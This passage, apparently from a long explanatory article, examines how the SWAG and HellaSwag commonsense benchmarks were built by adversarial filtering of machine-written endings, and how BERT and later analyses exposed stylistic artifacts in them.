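The captions came from two existing collections. ActivityNet Captions describes 20,000 YouTube clips of 203 activities, such as gymnastics and playing the guitar. The Large Scale Movie Description Challenge (LSMDC) has 128,000 captions from film scripts and audio descriptions. The LSMDC's makers replaced characters' names with "someone", so the word appears in many SWAG sentences. Consecutive film captions can describe events far apart in time, so Zellers and colleagues left out pairs more than 25 seconds apart. They also dropped sentences that were very short, had no verb phrase or contained very rare words. SWAG has 62,118 questions from films and 51,439 from ActivityNet.

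The SWAG researchers considered and rejected a third collection, Visual Madlibs, in which crowd workers had guessed what might happen after the moment shown in a picture. Those sentences are about the right subject, but their language and tenses differ from those of the video captions, so mixing them in could have given a classifier another way to tell endings apart.

### Writing the wrong answers

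The generator was an LSTM language model that Zellers and colleagues trained first on a large collection of books and then on the video captions. Its perplexity on captions not used in training was 31.2, roughly equivalent to choosing each next word from 31 equally likely words. They trained a second model alongside it to predict sentences from last word to first, and later used both models in the filtering.

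A generator that had memorized the captions might reproduce the real ending and put a right answer among the wrong ones. To prevent this, SWAG divided the captions into five parts and trained five generators, each on four of the parts. Each generator wrote endings only for the part it had not seen.

Beam search, a standard technique for choosing words, looks for the most probable sentences overall, so its output is more predictable than human writing. A classifier can spot such text by its low perplexity, so Zellers and colleagues sampled the endings word by word instead. They call this greedy sampling, but it must have involved some randomness, since always taking the most probable next word would produce the same ending 1,023 times.

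The endings tend to use words that suit the topic while making little physical sense. In one of the generator's attempts at the cake recipe, sugar "is using a red sponge to add eggs and parsley". Zellers and colleagues considered such endings ideal because a person can see at once that they are wrong, but a program that only matches topics can't rule them out.

### What makes a dataset adversarial

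In the paper's definition, a dataset is adversarial for a given type of model if the model fails to generalize on it, even when the training and test examples come from the same source. In mathematical terms, the builders want a high value of *I*:

*I*(*D*, *f*) = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ *L*( *f* with parameters θ₋ᵢ, example *i* )

θ₋ᵢ = the θ that minimizes *L*( *f* with parameters θ, *D* without example *i* )

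The symbols have these meanings:

- *D* is the dataset. It has *N* examples, each with an input *x*ᵢ and a correct label *y*ᵢ.
- *f* is a type of classifier, such as a bag-of-words model, and θ is the set of numbers it learns during training.
- *L* is the loss, a penalty for bad predictions. With the usual cross-entropy loss, giving the correct label a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and giving it a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30.
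- θ₋ᵢ is what the classifier learns from every example except number *i*.
- *I* is the average loss on the examples left out.

Calculating *I* exactly would require leave-one-out evaluation, which means training *N* classifiers, each on all the examples but one, and testing each on the example left out. Under this measure, a test can't be made to look hard by putting all the unusual examples in the test portion, because every example has to remain hard for a classifier trained on all the others. This requirement also distinguishes SWAG from a challenge set such as HANS, whose questions deliberately differ from the training data.

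Under this definition, a dataset is adversarial only with respect to a particular *f*, so a high *I* for bag-of-words models doesn't guarantee that a stronger model would also do badly. The definition also doesn't require that the questions have good answers. A dataset with random labels would have a high *I*, since no classifier could learn anything from the other examples. Only the later checks by people could ensure that the questions were answerable.

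For SWAG, the builders could raise *I* only by choosing different distractors. Each context *i* has one real ending, *x*ᵢ⁺, and *N*⁻ = 1,023 machine-written ones. The aim is to choose a set *A*ᵢ of *k* = 9 machine-written endings for each context that makes *I* as high as possible across the whole dataset. Trying every combination is impractical, because there are about 3 × 10²¹ ways to choose nine endings from 1,023 for a single context. The contexts also affect one another, since a classifier learns from all of them together. Neural networks are usually trained by making many tiny adjustments, but that doesn't work here because an ending is either in the set or out of it.

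### The algorithm

Zellers and colleagues therefore used a procedure that improves the sets gradually. Every context begins with nine of its candidates, and then each iteration has four steps:

1. Divide the contexts at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train the filter model on the 80% to tell real endings from the current distractors.
3. For each context in the 20%, score the real ending and the nine distractors. A distractor is "easy" if it scores lower than the real ending.
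4. Replace two of the easy distractors with candidates from outside the current nine that score higher than the ones they replace.

The procedure then starts again with a new random split and continues until it converges. In the paper's notation, step 3 finds the set

*A*ᵢ(easy) = { *j* in *A*ᵢ : *f*(*x*ᵢ⁺) > *f*(*x*ᵢⱼ⁻) }

where *x*ᵢⱼ⁻ is distractor number *j* for context *i*, and *f* gives a higher score to an ending that looks more like a real one.

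The split in step 1 is temporary and separate from the finished dataset's training and test split. It keeps the filter model from scoring contexts it has trained on. The model might have memorized which of their endings were real, and its scores would then be useless for finding a style that machine-written endings share. Because the split changes every time, the final dataset should be about equally hard however anyone divides it, which approximates the leave-one-out aim without *N* separate training runs.

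Zellers and colleagues plot the filter models' accuracy over roughly 140 iterations. Since each context is in the held-out 20% about once every five iterations, the average context would have been held out about 28 times and had at most 56 replacements, drawn from more than a thousand candidates.

### One iteration by hand

The toy example below uses the mixer and the butter, with sets of four distractors instead of nine. The real ending and the first four distractors come from the paper. The three spare candidates and all the scores are invented.

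| Ending for "Sugar…" | Invented score | Status before the iteration |
|---|---|---|
| is added to the mixing bowl | 0.70 | real ending |
| is placed in the oven | 0.80 | distractor, hard |
| is put on top of the vegetables | 0.55 | distractor, easy |
| is using a red sponge to add eggs and parsley | 0.25 | distractor, easy |
| is putting vegetable fruits | 0.10 | distractor, easy |
| is poured into the other butter | 0.75 | spare |
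| is mixed with a ladder | 0.60 | spare |
| is the of a bowl | 0.05 | spare |

Three of the four distractors score below 0.70 and are therefore easy. Suppose the program picks the two with the lowest scores, the vegetable fruits (0.10) and the red sponge (0.25). It can replace the vegetable fruits with the other butter (0.75) and the red sponge with the ladder (0.60). It can't use "is the of a bowl", which scores lower than either. The distractors' average score rises from 0.425 to 0.675, and two of them now outscore the real ending, up from one.

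The paper is slightly inconsistent about which new distractors qualify. The pseudocode, which the steps above follow, requires only that a new distractor outscore the one it replaces. The accompanying text describes the new distractors as ones that the model misclassifies. The ladder ending would fail that stricter rule, because the filter model still ranks the real ending above it. The difference probably matters little over many iterations, since a distractor that is still easy can be replaced in a later round, but anyone who reimplements the method has to choose one rule.

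In the next iteration, a new filter model trains on the revised sets. If the old model mainly detected bad grammar and most of the ungrammatical endings are gone, the new one has to use another difference, such as an overused word. An ending removed earlier can return if the new model scores it highly.

The paper doesn't give a numerical rule for when to stop filtering. *MCScript2.0* (2019), a reading-comprehension dataset about everyday activities, adapted the algorithm and stopped once an iteration changed no more than 50 wrong answers. Its classifier's accuracy fell close to chance after a single iteration. People can also write the wrong answers. For ART, the abductive reasoning dataset, Bhagavatula and colleagues had crowd workers make a plausible explanation implausible by adding or removing at most four words.

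SWAG's adversarial filtering algorithm keeps each question and changes its wrong answers, but some benchmark builders now use the name for deleting whole questions. The Korean benchmark *KMMMU* (2026), for example, cites SWAG's method but discarded every question that any of four models answered correctly, which left 3,466 of 68,214.

### The four filter models

The choice of filter model determines which clues the procedure can remove. A filter model that was good at commonsense reasoning would cause trouble, because it would find the ridiculous endings easy and keep replacing them with sensible ones. Many of the "wrong" answers would then be right. Zellers and colleagues wanted to remove only differences of style, so they combined four models that each pick up on a different aspect of it:

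- **Perplexity and length.** A small neural network receives the lengths of the context and the ending, along with measures of how predictable each is to the language models, alone and given the other. It also receives the probability of the ending's last word, because the generator had to stop at 25 words or punctuation marks and sometimes broke off in the middle of a sentence.
- **Word choice.** A bag-of-words model averages the word vectors of the second sentence.
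- **Short phrases.** A convolutional network scans the second sentence in windows of two to five words.
- **Sentence structure.** An LSTM reads the second sentence in both directions, but with every word outside the 100 most common replaced by its part of speech. It can learn typical sentence patterns without knowing what the sentence is about.

Another small network combines the four models' outputs into one score, and the whole ensemble trains together in each iteration. The ensemble uses no information from the first caption except the measures of length and predictability.

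To save computing time, the first 100 iterations used only the model based on perplexity and length. Filtering made that model perform badly, but the ensemble's accuracy stayed high. Evidently, endings can match real ones in length and predictability but still differ in vocabulary and phrasing. The ensemble's accuracy dropped substantially only after the other three models were added to the filtering. Over the whole run it fell from about 60% to nearly chance, which is 10% for a choice between one real ending and nine distractors. Zellers and colleagues had also tried an older approach that filters wrong answers by simple rules about perplexity, but the resulting questions were still easy to answer from superficial cues.

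That drop shows the procedure worked against these four models. They were weak even by 2018 standards, and none of them used ELMo's word vectors.

### Human checks and cost

Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw each context with its real ending and five of the nine machine-written endings that had survived filtering. They rated each ending as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and picked the best and second best.

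| Type of ending | Best | Second best | Neither | Likely | Unlikely | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 53.5% | 20.2% | 26.3% | 80.3% | 19.0% | 0.7% |
| Machine-written | 9.3% | 15.9% | 74.8% | 33.3% | 57.5% | 9.1% |

Workers clearly preferred the real endings, but they rated a third of the machine-written endings as likely and almost a fifth of the real ones as unlikely. What happens next in a video is often just one of several reasonable possibilities.

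The builders therefore kept a question only if the worker had ranked the real ending first or second, which happened 73.7% of the time. They threw out any machine-written ending that the worker had called gibberish or ranked in the top two, so at most four were left. For the 62% of questions with all four left, they set aside the one that seemed most likely to be true as a spare, which the experiments didn't use. If too few endings remained, they replaced the bad ones with other candidates and had the question judged again.

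When a worker ranked a machine-written ending first and the real one second, the builders made an extra question with the machine-written ending as the gold answer. SWAG has 25,618 of these questions, all in the training set. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Situations With Adversarial Generations* lists 73,546 training questions, so a machine wrote the gold answer for more than a third of them. In the validation and test sets, every gold answer is a real caption.

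After the first 1,000 contexts, Zellers and colleagues decided that workers agreed enough to assign just one to each remaining context, with periodic checks. Two workers gave an ending the same rank (best, second best or neither) 72% of the time. But two people ranking at random would agree on (1/6)² + (1/6)² + (4/6)² = 50% of the endings, because each must call one ending best, one second best and four neither. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.43 for the rankings, which is modest, and 0.39 for the likely, unlikely and gibberish ratings. Relying on a single worker is therefore a weakness of the dataset, because some questions must depend on one person's debatable opinion.

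A question that Potts uses in *Analysis methods in NLP*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, illustrates the risk. A man is throwing darts at a target. In the gold answer, another man "throws a dart at the target board". In one of the distractors, he "throws darts at a disk", which is hardly less likely.

The builders admitted only the workers who did best on a trial task and paid bonuses for accuracy. They dismissed anyone who, over ten or more tasks, ranked the real ending in the top two less than 55% of the time, compared with 33% for random ranking. This removed careless workers, but it could also have removed careful ones who disagreed with the captions, so some of the measured agreement may result from this selection.

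The median pay was $8.57 an hour. The whole dataset cost $23,000, or about 20 cents a question, for 113,557 questions.

### Results

Zellers and colleagues tested a range of models on the finished dataset, including two that had done well on SNLI. Where a model's design allowed, they tested it with three amounts of text: the ending alone, the whole second sentence (noun phrase and ending), or both sentences. The scores below are on the test portion, for models trained on questions whose gold answers were real captions. GloVe is a set of word vectors that, unlike ELMo's, don't change with the sentence.

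| Model | Ending only | Second sentence only | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| fastText | 26.9% | 27.8% | 28.0% |
| LSTM with GloVe | 31.8% | 32.4% | 43.6% |
| LSTM with ELMo | 42.9% | 46.7% | 50.6% |
| ESIM with GloVe | – | 35.1% | 52.7% |
| ESIM with ELMo | – | 45.7% | 59.2% |
| Five workers, majority vote | – | – | 88.0% |

The best model, ESIM with ELMo, scored almost 29 points below the workers. That gap is far larger than the uncertainty in the human score, which is roughly 6 points either way because it comes from only 100 questions. Training on the extra questions with machine-written gold answers made little difference and lowered the best score slightly, to 58.5%.

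SWAG also seemed to require something that ESIM had not learned from SNLI. Zellers and colleagues used a version of ESIM trained on SNLI to estimate whether each ending was an entailment, neutral or a contradiction. A simple model that chose an ending from these estimates scored 36.1%. ESIM did much better when they trained it on SWAG directly, which fits with the looser kind of inference that SWAG requires.

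As evidence that the filtering had worked, Zellers and colleagues compared fastText's scores on SNLI and SWAG. It scored 67.0% on SNLI from the hypotheses alone, but 29.0% on SWAG when its training data included the extra questions, only 4 points above chance. Single words were very weak clues. "Similar", one of the most revealing, indicated a wrong ending 81% of the time but occurred only about 16 times. Always choosing the shortest ending scored 27.0%, so the human checks had not reintroduced length as a strong clue.

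FastText's low score is weak evidence that few clues remain in the distractors. FastText counts words and short phrases, and the filter ensemble included a model of word choice and another of short phrases. The builders selected the distractors so that such models would fail, so the low score confirms that the filtering worked. A fair test for remaining clues needs a model unlike the ones in the filter.

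### Scores without the context

The same table contains such a test, and its results are much worse. Without the first caption, an LSTM with ELMo scored 42.9% from the endings alone and 46.7% from the second sentence, and ESIM with ELMo scored 45.7% from the second sentence. These partial-input baselines are about 20 points above chance. The best model with both sentences was 34 points above chance, so around 60% of its advantage over guessing was available without the context.

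Some of this may not be an artifact, because the noun phrase gives some information about the scene and general knowledge is enough to reject some endings in any context. One example, from the instructions to workers, is riding a horse "using a hose". Zellers and colleagues acknowledge that a broader definition of annotation artifacts might include such endings, but they chose to filter only for style.

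The effect of the word vectors is harder to explain away. Given only the endings, the LSTM scored 31.8% with GloVe and 11 points more with ELMo on the same text. The endings still contained information that the filter models, which were closer in strength to the GloVe version, had not detected, but that a model that had learned more about English could use.

One item in Hugging Face's description of the dataset suggests what the information might be. A man rides a motorcycle down a hall and into an elevator. In the gold answer, he rides into a casino and performs tricks. In one distractor he "looks at a mirror in the mirror", and in another he stops, "listening to a cup of coffee with the seated woman, who's standing". A reader could reject both distractors without knowing about the motorcycle or the elevator.

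The human checks may have made this worse. Workers removed the machine-written endings they ranked best or second best, which were presumably among the most natural. The remaining endings were more reliably wrong but probably easier to recognize as machine-written. Apart from the test for length, the paper doesn't measure how much the checks undid the filtering.

An analysis of the best model's mistakes points in the same direction. Zellers and colleagues took 100 validation questions that ESIM with ELMo had got wrong and asked five workers to compare the model's choice with the gold answer. The workers preferred the gold answer 94% of the time. Their reasons were:

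| Reason for preferring the gold answer | Share |
|---|---|
| It fits the situation better | 53.7% |
| The wrong ending is badly formed or makes no sense | 18.1% |
| The wrong ending is implausible in any context | 14.4% |
| Both endings seem equally likely | 12.0% |
| The wrong ending repeats what the context already implies | 1.8% |

The paper emphasizes the first row and concludes that the main obstacle was physical understanding of the situation. Some mistakes fit that explanation. After "An old man rides a small bumper car", the model predicted that several people would "get in the parking lot" and gave only a 7% probability to their getting stuck with other bumper cars. But the second and third rows, which make up almost a third of the reasons, describe faults that are visible without the context. A model could correct many of those mistakes by getting better at recognizing normal English,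 without getting better at predicting what happens next.

Zellers and colleagues saw part of this problem, writing that "subtle artifacts still likely remain" because the filter models relied only on style and mainly on the second sentence. They thought the models with ELMo were probably using these artifacts, but that the large gap to human performance meant solving SWAG would take more than exploiting them. They also pointed out that builders could rerun adversarial filtering with a better generator and better filter models as the field advanced. BERT passed 86% on SWAG within months, and *HellaSwag* repeated the procedure with BERT as the filter.

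## Why BERT came close to human accuracy on SWAG within months

The large gap between models and people on SWAG lasted eight weeks. The archived score table *Common Sense Reasoning on SWAG* lists the dataset under August 16, 2018 and Google's BERT under October 11. BERT answered 86.3% of the test questions correctly (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018), compared with 59.2% for the best model in the SWAG paper.

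| Model or person | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM with GloVe | 51.9% | 52.7% |
| ESIM with ELMo | 59.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT | – | 78.0% |
| BERT-Base (110 million parameters) | 81.6% | – |
| BERT-Large (340 million parameters) | 86.6% | 86.3% |
| Expert, 100 questions | – | 85.0% |
| Five workers, majority vote, 100 questions | – | 88.0% |

BERT-Large beat the expert and came within two points of the five workers. Its score is accurate to about half a point, because the test set has 20,000 questions, but the human scores could be off by six or seven points. These scores therefore can't show whether BERT was slightly worse or slightly better than people.

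GPT scored 78% on SWAG, closing about two thirds of the gap to human accuracy. OpenAI had released the model in June 2018, two months before SWAG came out.

Devlin and colleagues did very little to adapt BERT to SWAG. For each question, they gave it four texts, each made of the context and one of the endings. BERT turns each text into a list of numbers, *c*ᵢ. The only new part was another list of numbers, *v*, which fine-tuning adjusts along with the rest of the network. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results gives the ending's score, *v* · *c*ᵢ, and the model converts the four scores into probabilities:

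*p*(ending *i*) = exp(*v* · *c*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*v* · *c*ⱼ)

Three passes through the training questions were enough.

One of BERT's original training tasks does resemble SWAG. Besides filling in missing words, BERT had to judge whether one passage followed another in a book or Wikipedia article, or came from somewhere else. This task may have helped, but Devlin and colleagues measured its effect only on other tests. GPT scored 78% on SWAG without it, so the task is unlikely to be the main reason for BERT's score.

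In a 2018 New York Times article, reprinted by Pulse Nigeria as *Finally, a machine that can finish your sentence*, Cade Metz reported that BERT had answered SWAG's questions as well as humans did. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, where some of SWAG's authors worked, told Metz that BERT had passed the lab's common-sense test but that machines were still a long way from human common sense.

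### How much BERT had to learn from SWAG

*HellaSwag*, written by three of SWAG's four authors and two new colleagues, investigated how BERT had come so close to human accuracy. The team first fine-tuned BERT-Large on different numbers of SWAG questions. With only 64, it beat ESIM with ELMo, which had needed all 73,000 to reach 59%. BERT needed about 16,000 questions to approach human accuracy, and more data made little difference after that. For the small training sets, the team trained for ten passes and reported the best validation score at any point, which makes those results look slightly better than they would be in practice.

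*CODAH* (2019), which introduced another commonsense test, reports that BERT scored 75.2% on SWAG after training on 2,241 SWAG questions and 84.2% after training on the full training set. GPT gained more from the extra data, rising from 63.6% to 80.2%.

A model cannot learn much about everyday life from 64 captions, so either BERT had already learned most of what it needed, or the questions contained clues it could pick up quickly. The HellaSwag paper favored the second explanation and called models like BERT "rapid surface learners for a particular dataset".

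A later experiment complicates this. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested BERT on SWAG without any fine-tuning. They joined the context to each ending and scored the resulting text *S*, which has *n* words, by how predictable each word is from the others:

Score(*S*) = (1/*n*) × Σₖ log *P*(word *k* | the other words)

The model's answer is the ending with the highest score. Dividing by *n* reduces the effect of length. BERT-Large got 68.3% this way, and RoBERTa-Large got 76.1%. BERT therefore had about 70% of its eventual advantage over guessing before any training on SWAG, so fine-tuning can't be the source of most of that advantage.

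That advantage may not reflect common sense, because the method favors text that resembles ordinary English, and a real caption will often score higher than a clumsy machine-written one for that reason alone. Zhou and colleagues also tried the method on the part of HellaSwag that uses ActivityNet video captions, where GPT wrote the wrong endings. BERT-Large's accuracy was 39.5%. GPT's was 26.1%, barely above chance, as would be expected, since a language model tends to assign high probability to text it generated.

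### Removing the context and scrambling the endings

Next, the HellaSwag team trained and tested BERT-Large on three altered versions of SWAG. The first left out the context, so the model had only the four endings. The second kept the context but put the words of each ending in random order. The third combined the two changes.

| What BERT-Large received | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Context and endings | 86.7% |
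| Context and scrambled endings | less than 10 points lower |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Scrambled endings only | 60.4% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 25.0% |

When given only the endings, BERT kept about four fifths of its advantage over guessing. It scored 32 points higher than the best model in the SWAG paper given the same input, an LSTM with ELMo that reached 42.9%. The earlier partial-input baselines had therefore badly underestimated how much the endings alone helped identify the correct answer.

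The most surprising of these results is the 60.4% that BERT scored with no context and no word order, slightly higher than the best model of two months earlier had scored on complete questions. The HellaSwag paper concluded that during fine-tuning, systems probably learn mainly to detect stylistic patterns.

BERT may have picked up on more than style. Simple differences in word frequency can't explain its result, because FastText, which also ignores most word order, scored only 26.9% on the endings. BERT probably benefited from knowing which words belong together. A sentence about listening to a cup of coffee is odd even when its words are jumbled. Recognizing this takes some knowledge of the world, but not the ability to predict what happens next in a scene. Either way, a model can find most of the answers without knowing what happened first, which weakens SWAG as a test of such prediction.

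### Did the full model ignore the context?

HellaSwag trained a separate BERT on SWAG's endings without the context, and it answered about three quarters of the questions correctly. The endings therefore contain enough clues to answer that many questions, but this result doesn't show whether the full model relied on them.

The full model scored 12 points higher than the endings-only model, so it must have made some use of the context. This gain is equivalent to correcting nearly half of the endings-only model's mistakes. The scores don't show whether the full model used the context on questions that both models could answer.

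Srikanth and Rudinger tested a full SNLI model directly by editing the premises, and showed that it could override clues in the hypothesis. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated a similar check in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. For NLI, they keep the hypothesis and replace the premise with one from another item chosen at random. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so a model that answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should switch to "neutral". The share of answers that change measures how much the model relies on the premise.

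The results varied widely by dataset. BERT-Large changed only 64% of its answers on MultiNLI when given an irrelevant premise, but it changed 98% on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test. Yet partial-input models beat the majority class by 32 to 71 points on the study's three reading-comprehension datasets. A high partial-input score therefore doesn't reliably predict how a model behaves when it sees the full input.

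Inattention can also be easy to fix. When Elazar and colleagues added mismatched pairs labeled "neutral" to MultiNLI's training data, the share of changed answers for another model, T5-Large, rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%.

A SWAG version of this check would pair a question's four endings with a context from a different question, so the context would no longer favor any of them. If BERT still chose the original gold answer about three quarters of the time, it would be judging the endings by themselves. Nearly random choices would be evidence against HellaSwag's explanation.

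Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2019) independently raised the same general problem in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, asking whether rising scores on SWAG and the Winograd Schema Challenge represented real progress toward common sense. A Winograd question asks what a pronoun refers to, as in "Paul tried to call George on the phone, but he wasn't successful." The first version of the critique, *On the Evaluation of Common-Sense Reasoning in Natural Language Understanding* (Cheung, Trichelair and colleagues, 2018), covered only Winograd questions. The 2019 paper added a case study of SWAG.

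Their checks on the Winograd questions are useful for judging any commonsense test:

- **Switching.** If Paul and George trade places, the answer should change as well. Three English speakers agreed that 131 of the questions still made sense after such a switch. A model that understands the sentence should get both versions right.
- **Association.** When a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to "get it repaired", the word "repaired" already suggests the roof. The annotators unanimously found such a giveaway in 37 questions, which a model could answer by word association.
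- **Luck.** The challenge has only 273 questions with two options each. A program that guesses has a 4% chance of scoring above 55%, and if ten such programs try, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than one in three.

SWAG has 20,000 test questions, too many for luck to explain BERT's result, but association could explain part of it. The altered-input scores are not enough to test understanding, which requires changing the situation and checking whether the answer changes with it. Zhou and colleagues did this with examples from three other commonsense tests, using 75 edited examples for each of four kinds of edit. "People usually like wealth", for example, makes more sense than "People hardly like wealth", but the reverse is true if "hate" replaces "like". For three of the four kinds of edit, BERT-Large, again without fine-tuning, got one version right and the other wrong in about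 three quarters of the cases, often by sticking to its original choice.

### Moving from one dataset to another

If training on SWAG had taught BERT to predict everyday events, some of that ability should have carried over to similar tests. The HellaSwag team trained BERT-Large on SWAG and tested it on HellaSwag, and vice versa. Both datasets use ActivityNet captions, but SWAG adds film captions and HellaSwag adds how-to articles from WikiHow. To keep the comparison fair, the team excluded from the tests any video caption that appeared in either training set.

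| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | HellaSwag | 46.7% |
| SWAG | HellaSwag | 34.6% |
| SWAG | HellaSwag, WikiHow part | 28% |
| HellaSwag | SWAG, film part | 69% |

The model that had nearly matched humans on SWAG was only 3 points above guessing on WikiHow. The HellaSwag team took this as a sign that "learning general commonsense reasoning was hardly necessary to solve SWAG". The result is good evidence that high accuracy on SWAG doesn't imply a general ability to choose sensible continuations.

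The transfer result is weaker evidence about how BERT answered SWAG's own questions. The how-to articles cover different subjects, and their endings are about three times as long as the video captions. HellaSwag also chose its wrong endings because they fooled BERT-Large. Even a BERT trained on HellaSwag scored only 43% on the WikiHow validation questions. The fairest measure of the failure to transfer is the 15-point gap between that score and the SWAG-trained model's 28%, rather than the 59-point gap between SWAG and WikiHow.

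Training on HellaSwag may have added little to what BERT had already learned about normal English. The 69% in the other direction looks like successful transfer, since HellaSwag has no film captions, but in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, BERT-Large scored about the same on SWAG as a whole without fine-tuning.

*CODAH* uses SWAG's four-option format, but people wrote its questions and wrong answers and tried to make them difficult for models. A BERT trained only on SWAG scored 41.3% on these questions, while one trained on 80% of them scored 67.5% on the rest. The difficulty was partly deliberate, as with HellaSwag, but the low score still shows that people could easily write questions in this format that a SWAG-trained model would get wrong.

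Still, training on SWAG helped models on CODAH. When BERT trained on just 20% of CODAH's questions, it scored 51.6%, and adding SWAG to the training data raised this to 63.2%. GPT gained just as much, from 45.3% to 56.9%. With 80% of CODAH available, SWAG added only 2 points for BERT. The models may have learned something general from SWAG about how events unfold, or they may simply have had more practice at comparing four endings. Either way, they had learned more than the habits of one text generator, because CODAH's human-written answers don't share those habits.

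### The language model that wrote the wrong endings

SWAG filtered its wrong endings with four weak models of style. HellaSwag repeated the process with BERT as the filter, but this didn't fix the dataset, so the weakness of the original filter doesn't alone explain BERT's success.

They used the ActivityNet part of SWAG and started with the endings that its LSTM generator had written. They repeated the adversarial filtering with a fresh copy of BERT-Large as the filter model in each round, and measured its accuracy on choices between one real ending and three wrong ones. After many rounds, accuracy settled at around 75% and wouldn't go any lower. (It is a coincidence that this is so close to the endings-only score, which comes from a different experiment.)

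Zellers et al. (2019) then ran the same procedure on endings written by GPT, which they had fine-tuned on the captions. BERT's accuracy fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The captions and the filter were the same, so the difference must have come from the generator.

Filtering can only choose among the endings it is given. If every LSTM ending has some fault that BERT can detect, such as losing track of who is doing what, then replacing one with another still leaves a detectable fault, no matter how many rounds are run or how good the filter is. A weaker filter hides this problem because its accuracy falls to chance once the faults *it* can detect are gone, as happened with the four style models in 2018.

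The comparison somewhat exaggerates GPT's advantage, because the HellaSwag team made it before anyone had checked the endings, and some of GPT's "wrong" endings were reasonable. On a sample of the filtered ActivityNet questions, a majority vote of five workers was right only 60% of the time. After workers helped replace the reasonable endings and the team kept the best questions, people scored 94% and BERT-Large 52%. Ambiguous questions therefore explain some of the drop below 30%, but the finished questions were still much harder for BERT than SWAG's.

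SWAG's filter also contributed to BERT's high accuracy. When the team used SWAG's style models to filter GPT-written endings for WikiHow articles, BERT-Large's accuracy hardly fell. GPT could write endings that were difficult for BERT, but SWAG's filter could not pick them out.

Repairing SWAG therefore requires a better source of wrong answers as well as a better filter. One option is to have people write the wrong answers. For ART, an abductive reasoning dataset, Bhagavatula and colleagues used BERT as the filter but had crowd workers write the wrong answers so that they would match the style of the right ones. The team also collected several right answers for each question, so the filtering algorithm could select the right answer as well as the wrong one.

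The HellaSwag team instead kept using machine-written wrong endings but had a stronger model write them. This left a difference between human and machine writing that later models could detect. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) tested large language models on several benchmarks without showing them the questions. Accuracy was highest on HellaSwag, where a LLaMA model got 58.5% from the answer options alone. HellaSwag was also the only benchmark in the comparison that paired human-written right answers with machine-written wrong ones. The paper advises dataset builders to produce all the options in the same way.

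## HellaSwag: repeating the procedure with stronger models, and the flaws later found in its questions

*HellaSwag* kept SWAG's four-option format and filtering algorithm but changed most of the rest. The dataset's full name lists some of the changes: Harder Endings, Longer contexts, and Low-shot Activities for Situations With Adversarial Generations. In one question, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. The answer marked correct is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. In one distractor, she gets into the bathtub with the dog.

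| | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the right endings | ActivityNet and film captions | ActivityNet captions and WikiHow articles |
| Generator | LSTM | GPT |
| Filter model | four models of style | BERT-Large |
| Human checks | usually one worker per question | several rounds |
| Test questions on unfamiliar activities | not separated | half of the test set |

### The generator, the filter and the texts

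HellaSwag replaced SWAG's LSTM generator with GPT and its style-model filter with BERT-Large, because experiments on SWAG had shown that both originals were too weak. Like SWAG's generator, GPT sampled its words at random instead of searching for the most probable sentence. For WikiHow endings, HellaSwag also excluded the least likely words at each step, which together made up the last 2% of the probability.

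In some rounds of filtering, BERT's training failed and it did no better than guessing. The team replaced no endings after those rounds because the scores would have been meaningless. The team also varied BERT's settings between rounds, choosing the learning rate at random and switching between a version of BERT that recognizes capital letters and one that ignores them. This may have kept the surviving endings from being tailored to one configuration.

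The team dropped SWAG's film captions and collected 80,000 passages from WikiHow, on subjects such as making an origami owl and surviving a bank robbery. These passages are longer and more varied than video captions. The right ending is the text that follows in the article. GPT wrote fewer good endings at this length, so the filter kept five distractors for each WikiHow context, compared with nine for each video caption.

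Both sources sort their material into categories, such as "shaving" and "sharpening knives" for the videos. The team kept some categories, including "sharpening knives", out of the training data and drew half of the validation and test questions from them. A model that had learned how everyday events unfold should do about as well on unfamiliar activities as on familiar ones.

### How long an ending should be

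The team tried WikiHow endings of one, two and three sentences. BERT's accuracy began between 70% and 90% and fell as the filtering replaced the endings it recognized, but it settled at a different level for each length:

| Length of ending | BERT-Large's accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|
| One sentence | about 35% |
| Two sentences | about 40% |
| Three sentences | about 50% |
| Guessing | 25% |

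(The figure for one sentence comes from the paper's text. A caption in the same paper puts it at chance level.)

Each extra sentence gives GPT another chance to make a mistake that BERT can detect, but it also gives people more information to judge by. The team chose contexts of about three sentences and endings of two sentences to reach what it called a "Goldilocks zone", where generated text is ridiculous to people but a strong classifier often mistakes it for real text.

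Human accuracy before any checking supports this choice. On the two-sentence WikiHow endings, which average 41 tokens, people were right 93.5% of the time and BERT 41.1%. On the video captions, where endings average 13 tokens, people were right only 60% of the time. But the two sources also differ in subject and style, and the paper has no human scores for WikiHow endings of one or three sentences. The evidence that length causes the difference is therefore weaker for people than for BERT.

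### Replacing distractors that people found plausible

As with SWAG, workers saw each context with the real ending and five distractors that had survived the filter. After each round, the team kept the real ending and the three distractors that workers liked least, and replaced the other two with new candidates. This could remove a confusing ending before the next worker saw the question.

Workers differ in reliability, so the team used each worker's record to estimate how likely an ending was to be the real one if that worker ranked it best. It combined the workers' opinions by multiplying these estimates, then kept the questions with the highest estimated agreement, 25,000 from ActivityNet and 45,000 from WikiHow. The paper gives the total as 70,000, but the released files contain about 60,000. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) lists 39,905 training, 10,042 validation and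 10,050 test questions.

The checks had very different effects on the two sources:

| | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|
| People, before the checks | 60% | 93.5% |
| People, finished questions | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| BERT-Large, before the checks | 25.5% | 41.1% |
| BERT-Large, finished validation questions | 54.7% | 42.9% |

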